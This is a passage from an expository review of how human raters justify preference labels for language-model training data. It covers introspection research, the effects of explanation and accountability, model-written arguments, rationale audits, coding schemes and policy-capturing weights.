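More justifications matched the real choice than the swapped one. Some participants probably wrote from memory without looking closely at the page, and others may have noticed a mistake but carried on because they were being paid to finish. Language models sorted most of the justifications, with manual checks, so the exact shares are less certain than the count of objections.

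The result seems to be better evidence about rationales than about preference labels, though Wu treats it as a warning about the labels. Participants had already clicked on the reply they preferred before the experimenter reversed the choice. An ordinary project would have stored the correct label next to a justification that, about a fifth of the time, praised the other reply. Ordinary projects don't swap replies on purpose, but a software bug could, and this experiment suggests that few raters would report it. Keeping both replies and the rater's choice on the screen while the rater writes is an easy precaution.

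### When a verbal report can be trusted

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) responded to Nisbett and Wilson (1977) with a theory of which reports to believe. People can report what they are attending to because they hold it in short-term memory, but it can be lost within seconds when their attention shifts. After that, they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, which works best with specific cues, or infer what they must have been thinking. If they never attended to the cause of a judgment, they can only infer it.

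The most trustworthy reports are therefore those people give while they think, followed by those they give straight afterwards about one particular occasion. Ericsson and Simon argued that the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review mostly collected other kinds of reports. Some questions supplied so much background that people could answer without remembering anything. Often people were questioned too long after the event. Other questions were about things people had never had in memory, such as how they would have reacted under different conditions. The *Rabbit, Run* question has this last flaw, because a student who has read one version has no memory of being moved by the other.

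They also cite experiments in which reports and behavior agreed almost perfectly. In one card-sorting task, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, the reasons people gave fitted their placements on all but 2 of 1,962. But people in such tasks are deliberately testing rules, so they are already thinking about the rule when asked. Raters do something similar when they look up a drug interaction, but not when they simply find reply A pleasant.

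A stated reason can also look false because the analyst describes the same thing differently. Ericsson and Simon note that people in learning experiments often report a rule that correlates with the experimenter's rule but is not identical to it. These people may well be reporting the rule they used. Likewise, a rater who usually prefers long replies and writes "more thorough" may be giving the true reason, although an analyst who counts words would see an unadmitted preference for length.

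The reasons a rater gives are much stronger evidence than the ones they leave out. A rater whose rationale mentions only accuracy may still have cared about tone. Ericsson and Simon openly acknowledge such gaps, and they say that Nisbett and Wilson's conditions for accurate reports agree with theirs. Both pairs would expect a rater to report more accurately when asked "What did you notice as you read these two replies?" right after labeling than when asked "What do you generally look for?" at the end of the day. The replay that He and colleagues used should help raters remember, but it can't recover a cause they never noticed.

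The psychologist Peter White, quoted by Johansson and colleagues, wrote in 1987 that Nisbett and Wilson's claim was "at present untestable". Researchers had no measure of introspective access apart from the accuracy of people's reports, and they could not agree on where a mental process ends and its product begins. Comparing people with onlookers doesn't show whether people have introspective access, since an onlooker can correctly guess what another person actually remembers. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept a related criticism, that evidence for unconscious influence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but they think there is more such evidence than the critics allow.

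The most encouraging recent evidence that people know their own reasons comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In five studies, people chose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes or movies, and then described how they had chosen. The researchers fitted computational models to the choices and compared the results with the descriptions. Accuracy varied a good deal between people but was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. Raters probably know more about their reasons than the stockings experiment suggests, because choosing between two chatbot replies is more like choosing a home than choosing between identical stockings. They may still describe their reasons less accurately than the people in these studies did, because the tone of a paragraph is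 harder to name than the rent of a home.

### How explaining a preference can change it

Ericsson and Simon's theory also predicts when asking will interfere with thinking. Thinking should change little when people say aloud what they are already attending to, but a request for reasons often makes them report things they would otherwise have ignored, which can change the process.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested whether giving reasons changes people's preferences. In their first study, 49 college students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half explained their choice of university major. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, ratings from students who had not analyzed the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with those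 of trained tasters, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For students who had given reasons, the correlation was 0.11. The tasters had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, according to a guide to the experiment from JoVE, a journal of video demonstrations, so the jams differed widely in quality.

In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analyzed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups made choices further from expert opinion than students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that looking for reasons draws attention to poor criteria, and that judging many attributes makes the options seem more alike. The second effect could matter for forms like HelpSteer3's, where raters give each reply five scores before stating a preference. If scoring makes two replies seem more alike, some clear preferences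 would become slight ones.

Explaining a preference doesn't always change it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) describe a change as likely when a reason that goes against the person's attitude happens to come easily to mind. They concede that the new attitude might be better informed, but think people often form satisfactory preferences without this kind of analysis. *The Devil Is in the Deliberation* (Nordgren and Dijksterhuis, 2009) reports five experiments in which deliberation made preferences less consistent. This result deserves some caution, because a later experiment with almost 400 people found no support for Dijksterhuis's better-known claim that people choose better between complex options after a distraction.

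The MIT Press Reader points out that most students in the jam study tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have partly forgotten the tastes. Five students in an early version gave reasons after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that sample is too small to be conclusive. Students may also have adjusted their ratings to match what they had just written, in case somebody checked. That explanation seems weaker, because in the guide by Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, the experimenter discards the reasons and keeps the ratings anonymous.

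The experts may also have been the wrong standard. A company that wants to sell jam to students needs to know what students like, even if trained tasters disagree. Similarly, a chatbot developer may want to know which tone ordinary users enjoy, even if experts prefer another.

### When having to justify a judgment improves it

Research on *accountability*, the expectation of having to justify a judgment to someone else, has found more favorable results. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people read the evidence in a murder case, and those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. People who knew before reading that they would have to justify it avoided this error. People who found out only after reading still made it, presumably because they had already formed an impression and could only defend it.

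Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the field in 1999 and concluded that only some kinds of accountability lead to more careful, self-critical thought. Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. The best audience is also well informed and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their judgment. When people know what the audience thinks, they tend to drift toward its view.

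The relevance experiment by McDonnell and colleagues, in which pasting excerpts made workers' ratings more accurate, fits this pattern fairly well. Workers knew from the start that they had to supply an excerpt that somebody could check, and the evidence was on the page in front of them. The jam tasters, by contrast, had to put a taste into words, which few people without training can do well, and they didn't expect anyone to read their reasons.

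These findings support asking for the reason before the label when there is a correct answer, and after it when the label should record a reaction. If a project needs both kinds of label, raters could first quickly pick the ibuprofen reply that is more pleasant to read, then explain their reasoning before picking the more accurate one. The two choices would be recorded as separate labels.

Raters also learn what their audience thinks from a detailed rulebook like HelpSteer3's. If accountability affects them as it affects other people, some would have shifted both their labels and their explanations toward the rules.

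### Arguments written by a model

Reasons supplied to raters can also change their labels. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* with common-sense questions, which most people can answer without an expert. They took 100 questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, and paired each with its correct answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o then wrote an argument for and an argument against each of the 200 answers. For example, one question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer is the bedroom, and GPT-4o's argument against it was that many people share one.

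Participants rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after seeing one argument or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, for 3,000 ratings in all. Ratings without any argument came from an earlier study by the same group.

| Answer | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, correct | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
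| Social, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General, correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its rating in every row, by more than a point for correct answers. Arguments for wrong answers raised their ratings by almost half a point. On the social questions, a correct answer with an argument against it scored slightly lower than a wrong answer with an argument for it. The arguments only described circumstances in which the answer would be more or less likely, and contained no new evidence.

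Arguments for correct answers unexpectedly lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious. Part of the drop might instead come from comparing new participants with those of an earlier study. That problem doesn't affect the comparison between arguments for and against, because the researchers collected both sets of ratings in the same way. Those ratings differ by 0.6 to 1.1 points in every row, which is large on a five-point scale.

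The study tested arguments from one model on English-speaking participants in the United States. It included no arguments written by people, so it doesn't show that a model's text is more persuasive than a person's. A model's text can still bias labels if it is persuasive at all. If raters read a model's analysis before they choose, their labels will partly reflect the model's opinion, and comparing the model with those labels later will overstate how well it agrees with people.

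Showing both sides doesn't solve this. With both arguments, ratings of correct answers still fell by about 0.7 points, while ratings of wrong answers hardly changed, so the two became harder to tell apart. A balanced analysis of the ibuprofen replies could also make a clear medical error look like a matter of opinion.

The usual quality statistics won't reveal the problem either. *Closing the Loop* (2023) reports that raters who looked for sponsored posts on social media agreed with one another more when they saw explanations from ChatGPT. Agreement rose on every measure, and even among the least reliable raters. The explanations may have pointed out real signs of sponsorship, but raters who all read the same mistaken explanation would also agree more. A project needs some correct answers from another source to tell which happened. This is another reason to show raters a model's analysis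 only after they have answered, as *PrivacyAlign* does.

### Which uses need the true cause

How much this matters depends on how a project will use its rationales. Some uses require only that a reason be true of the item. If a rater writes that reply B is wrong about the interaction, a second rater can check that, a developer can fix it, and a model can learn to write critiques that point out such errors. The statement is equally useful if the rater actually chose reply A for its friendly opening. For these uses, a project should focus on checking the stated faults and can largely ignore the rater's actual motives.

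For predicting a rater's labels, rationales are useful if adding them improves a model's accuracy on new pairs, even if they misdescribe the rater's thinking. Relying on them is riskier when the new pairs differ from the old ones. If a rater credits accuracy but responds to warmth, a model that has learned to follow the stated reason will predict the wrong choice when the warmer reply is less accurate.

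Any claim about why people chose as they did has to identify the true cause. In the ibuprofen example, an analyst might discard the votes for tone and length and keep the two for accuracy, but this only makes sense if accuracy really decided those two. The true cause also matters for a report that users care more about honesty than charm, and for a model meant to reproduce how a particular person thinks as well as what they choose. Written reasons can suggest such claims, but testing them requires changing one factor at a time or estimating its weight from many labels. Raters' explanations are almost no help with influences they don't notice, such as the order of the replies, so a project should randomize the order and measure its effect directly.

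## Checking rationales and measuring which factors drive the labels

A project should check its rationales before estimating which factors drive the labels, because there is little point in counting or modeling reasons that are empty, copied, or about the wrong reply.

### What to check in each rationale

A rationale should support its label. If a rater in the ibuprofen example picks reply A but writes "B gets the facts right", either the click or the text is a mistake. A rationale should also refer to something in the item, so one that praises reply A for stating the maximum dose fails if reply A gives no dose. It should say more than "A is better", which would fit any pair. Finally, it should be the rater's own work, not a chatbot's.

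*PrivacyAlign* describes an unusually thorough procedure for everything except the chatbot problem. Its 599 raters compared messages that AI agents had drafted for a user. In one scenario, an aid worker asks an agent to email a logistics officer about households that need extra food rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. One draft includes only this information, while the other adds medical notes on the families' malnutrition. A rater who preferred the plainer draft wrote that it "only shares operational data" and listed the medical details the other draft disclosed.

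The work on each pair of drafts goes in this order:

1. The rater marks whether each draft leaks sensitive information or misses relevant information, and describes every fault.
2. The rater chooses a preference and explains it.
3. After the rater submits these answers, the page shows a model's list of the information in each draft, with no judgment about privacy.
4. The rater may revise any answer before saving the item.
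5. After collection, another language model audits every explanation, and the researchers personally review raters whose explanations it often flags.

The interface requires at least 12 words for the explanation and 6 for each fault. It also warns raters who prefer the only draft they marked as leaking, who declare a tie between drafts with different faults, or who save an item within 90 seconds. Raters can dismiss these warnings, which seems right because a careful person might prefer a draft with a trivial leak to one that leaves out half the message.

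The auditing model sees the scenario, both drafts, the rater's labels and the explanation. It is instructed not to judge which draft is better. It scores the explanation from 1 to 5. A 3 requires at least one concrete detail from a draft, and a 4 requires a comparison with details from both. The model also identifies which draft the explanation favors, looks for statements that contradict the ticked boxes, and checks each factual claim against the text. When the researchers confirmed that a rater's work was poor, they removed all of it.

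In Wu's experiment with swapped chatbot replies, more than half of the justifications either praised the rejected reply or were too vague, so an audit like this would probably have flagged them.

However, the audit can't test whether an explanation is sincere, and it penalizes some honest answers. A rater who truthfully wrote "A felt kinder" would get a low score, and the audit has a tag for explanations that judge only by style. Penalizing such explanations makes sense for a dataset about privacy, but in a study of what users enjoy in a chatbot, the same audit would remove some of the most useful answers.

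Good explanations also depend on what raters can see. In *PrivacyAlign*, raters agreed fairly well on preferences (a kappa of 0.61) and leaks (0.56), but barely more than chance on missing information (0.12). The last figure is low mostly because raters marked only 16.5% of drafts as missing something. Two raters ticking that box at random at the same rate would agree 72% of the time, and the raters actually agreed 76% of the time. Raters also never saw the emails and records that the agent had read, so they could usually notice a missing fact only if the other draft contained it.

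### Rationales written by a chatbot

*PrivacyAlign* describes no test for explanations that a rater copied from a chatbot. Its audit could not detect them, because chatbots are good at specific, consistent comparisons and their text would probably score higher than most people's.

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers in a summarizing task had used a language model. Project staff can record typing and pasting, look more closely at long explanations that arrive in a single paste, and phone a few raters to ask them to talk through a recent choice. Neither the recordings nor the calls can prove that a rater used a language model, since some honest people write their drafts in another program and others forget why they chose what they did. Software for detecting machine-written text makes too many mistakes to justify removing someone on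 its results alone.

### Having people judge the explanations

People can also check rationales, at least on a sample. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected about 12,600 judgments from eight crowd workers on how completely language models (and a few people) had answered questions about news articles. An independent expert read 630 of the explanations and found 87% of them plausible, with rates for individual workers ranging from 74% to 94%. The researchers hid the workers' labels so that the expert would judge the explanation itself, not whether it justified the label.

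Some of the rejected explanations gave the correct answer to the question instead of criticizing the model's answer. Others came from workers who read the question differently from the expert. That isn't clearly a fault, and a single expert can't settle such cases.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had raters check their own and each other's explanations. Four raters labeled 500 sentence pairs for natural language inference, with more than one label allowed per pair, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, each rater saw all 1,933 explanations without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

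In one item, the premise is that newspaper preprints can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. Two raters said the hypothesis could be either true or false, because the premise gives only the lowest price. A third called it false because the text mentions cents, not dollars. This rater later rejected that explanation, although two of the other three accepted it. The fourth called the hypothesis true and more or less repeated it as the explanation, and all four later rejected that explanation.

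Raters accepted 89% of their own explanations, and at least two of the three other raters accepted 83% of the explanations. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if the people who gave it later rejected every explanation they had written for it. By this test, 129 of the 878 labels (about 15%) were errors, counting each distinct label once per item. The share would probably be lower in an ordinary dataset, since earlier raters had disagreed on all of these items.

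Agreement between the raters, measured with a statistic related to kappa that allows several labels per item, was initially 0.35. Removing the labels that raters had given but later rejected themselves raised it to 0.50, and keeping only the labels that their peers accepted raised it to 0.69. Filtering automatically produces some of this rise, as it did when Wang and colleagues filtered their preference scores.

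Raters who reject their own earlier explanation may also have changed their minds rather than noticed a mistake. They saw everyone's explanations for an item at once, and these may have swayed them, as GPT-4o's arguments swayed people in Palta and colleagues' experiment. Still, a label that its own rater no longer defends is a much better candidate for removal than one that few raters chose. The second round took each rater about 15 hours, on top of 26 for the first. A project with less time could run it only on items on which raters disagree.

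### Building a coding scheme

After removing the weak rationales, an analyst can count how many of the remaining ones mention each factor. A *coding scheme* is a list of factors with rules for recognizing each one. People apply it by reading the rationales, which catches more than a keyword search does.

The analyst starts by reading perhaps 50 rationales, noting every reason, and merging similar notes into a short list. For the ibuprofen replies, part of the list might look like this:

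| Code | Use it for | Example | Do not use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A statement that is right or wrong | "B is wrong about the interaction" | A fact that a reply leaves out |
| Completeness | A particular fact that a reply includes or leaves out | "B never mentions blood pressure" | General remarks about detail |
| Length | The amount of text | "A goes on too long" | Facts that the extra text contains |
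| Tone | The manner of the reply | "A sounds kinder" | How easy the reply is to follow |

The last column usually takes the most work. "A is more thorough" could refer to length or completeness, and two careful people might code it differently. One solution is to code it as completeness only if the rater names a fact, and as unclear otherwise. This is better than guessing, especially if the study is meant to find out whether raters reward length.

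Two people then code the same sample independently. Suppose they read 200 rationales, and both find tone in 24 of them and no tone in 160. Only the first coder finds it in another 6, and only the second in the remaining 10. They agree on 92% of the rationales, but they would agree on 73% by chance because tone is fairly rare. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73), or about 0.70, which is decent. The coders should calculate kappa for each code, because a good average can hide a code that the two apply inconsistently.

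The coders discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rules, and test them on new rationales, because testing on the old ones would mostly measure whether the coders remember the discussion. One person can then code the rest, or a language model can, if the team checks it against the human coders in the same way. Splitting rationales into atomic reasons beforehand makes the coding easier for both.

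Reading even a few judgments can reveal distinctions that a project's designers did not plan for. Wadhwa and colleagues read 20 judgments after collecting their data and noticed that workers who marked an answer as "missing minor" information often complained that it left out names or several small details, while some who chose "missing major" said that half the answer was missing. A sample of 20 is enough to find common complaints like these, but not rare ones.

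The analyst should report how many raters mention each factor, not just how many rationales mention it. If one rater wrote 300 of 1,000 rationales and mentioned tone in every one, tone would appear in at least 30% of the rationales even if no other rater mentioned it. This can easily happen because each person tends to explain their judgments in a fairly consistent way.

### Why frequent reasons may carry little weight

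Suppose a rater explains 100 choices, mentioning tone in 60 and a dangerous error in 5. In most of the 60, the friendlier reply was also more accurate, and the rater added "and it's friendlier" in passing. In all 5 cases with a dangerous error, the rater chose the safe reply even though it was shorter and colder. Even though the rater mentioned tone far more often, safety mattered more whenever the two conflicted.

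How often raters mention a factor also depends on which pairs they saw. People tend to explain a choice by what differs between the options, so a rater who cares about accuracy has no reason to mention it when both replies are correct. Guidelines can also raise or lower the counts, as HelpSteer3's rules seem to have done.

Coders can mark the main reason in each rationale, or the project can ask raters to rank their reasons. This helps separate the main reasons from remarks made in passing. Raters can't report influences they don't know about, so the analyst has to look for those in their choices.

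### Estimating weights from choices

*Policy capturing* means estimating the weight a rater gives each factor by fitting a statistical model to that rater's labels. Psychologists developed it in the mid-twentieth century to study expert judgment, and it works for preference pairs with few changes.

Imagine a rater who has to divide 100 points among three factors according to their importance. The rater gives 60 to accuracy, 20 to tone and 20 to length. An analyst then collects 400 of the rater's labels. For each pair, a pharmacist scores how much more accurate reply A is than reply B, another person compares their tone, and software counts the words. The rater should not supply these scores, because someone who likes a reply may also score it as more accurate. The analyst divides each set of differences by its standard deviation, so that one unit is a typical difference for that factor, and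 fits this model:

$$P(\text{rater prefers A}) = \sigma\big(b_1 \Delta_{\text{accuracy}} + b_2 \Delta_{\text{tone}} + b_3 \Delta_{\text{length}}\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability, as in the loss for reward models. The coefficients $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are whatever values best predict the rater's choices. Dividing each one by their total gives the fitted weights:

| Factor | Stated weight | Fitted coefficient | Fitted weight |
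|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 | 0.9 | 30 |
| Tone | 20 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Length | 20 | 1.8 | 60 |

The difference between the stated and fitted weights matters most when factors conflict. Suppose two replies have equal tone, but reply A is one unit more accurate and reply B is one unit longer. If the rater followed the stated weights (1.8 for accuracy and 0.6 each for tone and length, scaled to the same total as the fitted coefficients), reply A's score would be 1.2 and the rater would choose it 77% of the time. With the fitted coefficients, the score is −0.9 and the rater would choose reply A 29% of the time. A reward model trained on this rater's labels would learn to score the longer, less accurate reply higher, even if the rater praised accuracy in every rationale.

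Estimates like these need a lot of labels. If the three factors vary independently, 100 pairs would give the accuracy coefficient a standard error of about 0.3, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.5. With 400 pairs, the standard error would be half as large. *PrivacyAlign* limited each rater to six items, which captures a wide range of opinions but makes it impossible to estimate any one person's weights. Some datasets don't contain individual labels. Xu and colleagues point out that HelpSteer2 originally came with only average scores, although a later update added the individual ones.

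The effects of correlated factors are harder to separate. If longer replies are nearly always more accurate, the model can't reliably estimate how much length and accuracy each affect the labels. The analyst can separate the two by editing replies, for instance by padding a correct one without adding facts or by inserting an error into a long one, though the resulting pairs are less natural.

A gap between stated and fitted weights also doesn't prove that a rater lacks self-knowledge. Fitted weights apply only to the pairs in the set. If almost every reply in it is correct, accuracy can't decide many choices, even for a rater who cares about it a great deal. A rater who gives accuracy 60 points may be imagining replies with serious errors, and may be right about how they would judge those. Or the rater may follow a rule that the model can't represent, such as rejecting any reply with a dangerous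 error and choosing the longer of two safe ones. In a set with few dangerous errors, that rule would produce a large weight for length and a modest one for accuracy. To check for such a rule, the analyst can look separately at the pairs with a dangerous error.

### How well people know their own weights

The classic review, *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971), covers several studies that compared the weights fitted to people's judgments with the weights people gave when they divided points among the factors. People tended to overestimate the importance of minor factors and underestimate how much they relied on one or two major ones. Three factors usually accounted for more than 80% of what a model could predict about a person's judgments, even when that person had many more to consider.

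The psychologist Roger Shepard had suggested an explanation in 1964. People remember paying attention to each factor at one time or another, but don't notice that they seldom consider more than one or two at once. The same could easily happen in preference labeling. After a day's work, a rater can correctly remember thinking about accuracy, tone, length and layout, and so report balancing all four, even though they did this on hardly any single pair.

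Later reviews, including one by Brehmer and Brehmer in 1988, largely agreed that people have limited insight into their weights. But some of the problem may come from asking people to divide 100 points among factors, an odd task that few practice. In experiments published in 1989 and 1992, Reilly and Doherty instead showed people several sets of fitted weights, and a surprising number could pick out their own. Morris and colleagues' studies of how people choose homes or movies also suggest that people have more insight than the point-dividing task shows.

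These results suggest that raters know something about their weights but are bad at putting numbers on them. A project team that needs stated weights could instead ask raters to choose between conflicting qualities, with questions such as "Would you choose a correct reply over one that is twice as long but has a small mistake?" The team could then include a few such pairs in the ordinary work and check whether each rater's choices match their answers.

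### Weights for a whole crowd

When there are too few labels from each person to analyze individually, an analyst can pool everyone's choices and estimate how much weight the group gives each factor. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) did this for answers to mathematical and logical questions in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*. The title's "rationales" are worked answers by language models, not raters' reasons for a label. The choices came from two public datasets, with 1,367 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and 80 from the MT-Bench test set.

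The researchers took 12 attributes from earlier work, such as correctness, completeness, repetition and conciseness. Three language models scored every answer on each attribute, and the three lead researchers scored a random sample. They then trained a program built from many small decision trees to predict which answer people had preferred, and used a method called SHAP to work out how much each attribute contributed to the predictions. If the program's average prediction is 50% and it gives an answer an 80% chance of winning, SHAP divides the extra 30 points among the attributes, for example 20 for correctness, 15 for completeness and −5 for repetition.

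Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the strongest predictors in most versions of the analysis. Plausibility here means that an answer sounds right, whether or not it is. Its high rank could mean that people reward convincing mistakes, or just that correct answers to math problems usually sound right. SHAP describes which attributes the program relied on, and when two attributes nearly always occur together, the program may rely on either.

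The detailed results are less stable than the main finding. On MT-Bench, being informative counted against an answer using GPT-4o's scores but in its favor using Gemini's. Using the researchers' own scores, being consistent with the question also counted against an answer, though it is hard to believe that people really prefer inconsistent answers. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so some odd results like this are to be expected. The researchers acknowledge that they did not formally measure how well their human scorers agreed, that language models make unreliable judges, and that other kinds of tasks might give different results.

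The list of attributes, which includes conciseness but not length itself, also limits what the analysis can find. If visitors to Chatbot Arena simply liked longer answers, some of that preference would probably show up as a preference for completeness. The crowd's weights also may not describe any individual visitor, since half the visitors might care only about correctness and the other half only about clarity. The ranking is therefore a reasonable starting point for a coding scheme, but weak evidence about any individual's reasons.

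### What reasons reveal about disagreement

Raters who give the same label may have noticed different things, as the studies of natural language inference showed. Raters can also notice the same thing and label it differently. One article that Wadhwa and colleagues used describes protests in Egypt after the army removed President Mohamed Morsi. Asked whether Morsi has many supporters, a model cited the tens of thousands of people who had demonstrated against him. Two workers complained that the answer was about the wrong side, but one labeled it "missing all" and the other "missing major".

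These workers disagree about the scale rather than the answer, and the same is probably true of many disagreements between strict and lenient raters. In one part of the data, one worker called 69% of answers complete and another only 43%.

In another example, the question is how foreign powers are reacting to an election in Thailand. One worker called the model's answer complete. Another pointed out that it attributed a candidate's own worries to foreign governments, and labeled it "missing minor". The first worker probably overlooked this mistake. The two labels are one step apart, as in the Egyptian example, but this time the remedy is to show the first worker the mistake, since clearer definitions of the labels would not help.

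Statistics can separate some sources of disagreement without any reasons, provided that raters repeat their work. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the error in a label into three parts:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

The first part, $\beta_j$, comes from item $j$, which may be ambiguous. The second, $\rho_i$, comes from rater $i$, who may be careless or lack expertise. The last, $\sigma_{ijt}$, comes from occasion $t$, when the rater may have been tired.

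They applied this to the two rounds of VariErr. When an error meant departing from the consensus, items differed far more than raters, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale. When it meant later rejecting one's own explanation, raters differed far more (1.19) than items (0.05). A typical rater would reject about 7% of their own explanations, compared with 21% for a rater one standard deviation less consistent and 2% for one equally far in the other direction. These figures are rough because the dataset has only four raters, but they suggest that frequent disagreement with others may come from having difficult items, whereas a rater who often rejects their own explanations probably needs attention.

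Chew and colleagues also report that raters had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus on ambiguous items. But they identified the ambiguous items from the raters' own annotations, so this result is partly circular.

The format of the task also creates disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge the same 720 pairs of chatbot responses in two ways, by scoring each response alone and by choosing between the two. Overall agreement was similar (weighted kappas of 0.48 and 0.43), but the students disagreed about largely different items. Disagreement on an item in one format correlated at only 0.2 with disagreement on it in the other. Only two students judged each item, so chance must account for some of the mismatch. Even so, raters may disagree about an item in one format but not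 in another, and only their reasons could show what changed.

### Turning explanations into scores

When raters agree about a fault but disagree about the scale, a project can use their explanations to put the labels on a common scale. Wadhwa and colleagues call their method *explanation-based rescaling*. It works as follows:

1. A worker reads an article, a question and an answer, and labels the answer as complete, missing minor information, missing major information, or missing all of it. The worker also explains the label and lists any missing sentences.
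2. After collecting the labels, the researchers read some of the explanations and write a scoring guide. It takes off 5 to 30 points for minor omissions, at least 40 for a major one, and more than 50 if less than half of the correct information is present.
3. GPT-4 receives the article, the label, the explanation, the missing sentences and the guide, and gives a score from 0 to 100.
4. Answers that the worker called complete keep a score of 100, and those missing everything keep 0, because their explanations rarely contained anything that would change the score.

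Three experts applied the same guide by hand to 145 judgments, and the average of their scores was the standard. The table shows how many points, on average, each method's scores differed from this standard. The simplest method ignores the explanations and gives each label a fixed score of 100, 70, 30 or 0.

| Method | All labels | "Missing minor" | "Missing major" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score for each label | 10.1 | 15.1 | 12.8 |
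| GPT-4 without the guide | 12.9 | 15.6 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4 with the guide | 8.1 | 7.9 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4 with the guide, averaged for each label | 8.4 | 8.7 | 14.1 |

Rescaling with the guide had the smallest error overall and cut the error for minor omissions by almost half, but it did slightly worse than the fixed scores for major omissions. Rescaling without the guide did worse than the fixed scores throughout, so the explanations helped only when the model was given the number of points to deduct for each kind of fault.

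The last row of the table makes the result look more modest. The researchers averaged GPT-4's scores for each label, getting about 79 for minor omissions and 51 for major ones. Using these averages worked almost as well as reading every explanation. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding better values for the labels, which a project could do by having experts score a small sample.

Reading each explanation does add some information about how the answers rank. Among answers with minor omissions, GPT-4's ranking had a correlation of 0.45 with the experts' ranking, not far below the 0.51 to 0.62 between pairs of experts. For major omissions, the correlation was only 0.20, but the experts barely agreed with one another there either, and their scores differed by 13 to 22 points on average. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model might follow the guide more closely, but it could not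 do much about a category on which the experts themselves disagree.

The method did not make the workers agree more: the correlation between pairs of workers was 0.33 before rescaling and 0.32 after. Wadhwa and colleagues present this as a success, since they wanted finer scores without erasing real differences of opinion. But if many disagreements were only about the scale, one would expect agreement to rise after rescaling. Agreement may have failed to rise partly because the method does not change the two extreme labels. The two workers who made the same complaint about the Egyptian answer would still be far apart, one with a score of 0 and the other probably near 50.

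## How expertise changes what raters look for

A pharmacist who compares the two ibuprofen replies would probably notice the false claim about the interaction first. A patient might notice only that reply A is kind and reply B is curt. Both would choose reply A. Older psychology studies of how experts and novices read the same material suggest which differences to expect in raters' rationales.

### Surface features and principles

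Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them. The two groups made almost the same number of piles. The undergraduates grouped problems that involved the same objects, such as blocks on inclined planes, while the PhD students grouped problems that the same law would solve, even when the problems looked nothing alike. The PhD students also took longer over the first sort, at 45 seconds per problem against 30, perhaps because it takes time to work out which law applies.

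The researchers then wrote 20 new problems that paired the same objects with different physical laws. Two of these problems were identical except for the question at the end. A novice sorted the set by objects and wording, and a physics professor sorted it by law, with one exception. A fourth-year student also sorted by law but made separate piles for different objects.

Another part of the study suggests that highlights can miss what separates experts from novices. Eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was. They circled largely the same words, and the experts' choices were nearly always a subset of the novices'. The difference appeared when people described in their own words what had led them to an approach. Two novices cited things named in the problem, such as friction and gravity, while two physicists cited conditions they had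 worked out, such as the absence of outside forces. Likewise, a pharmacist and a patient might both highlight "blood-pressure tablets", but only the pharmacist would be thinking of possible kidney damage, which neither reply mentions.

The contrast between experts and novices is less sharp than the original study by Chi and colleagues implies. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the task with three whole classes and got different results. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts relied mainly on principles but did worse when problems were misleadingly similar on the surface. Presumably, a confident tone can also mislead a pharmacist, though less often than it misleads a patient.

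### Which information experts use

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed studies of professionals such as auditors and livestock judges. He concluded that experts differ from novices more in which information they use than in how much, because experts can tell what is relevant.

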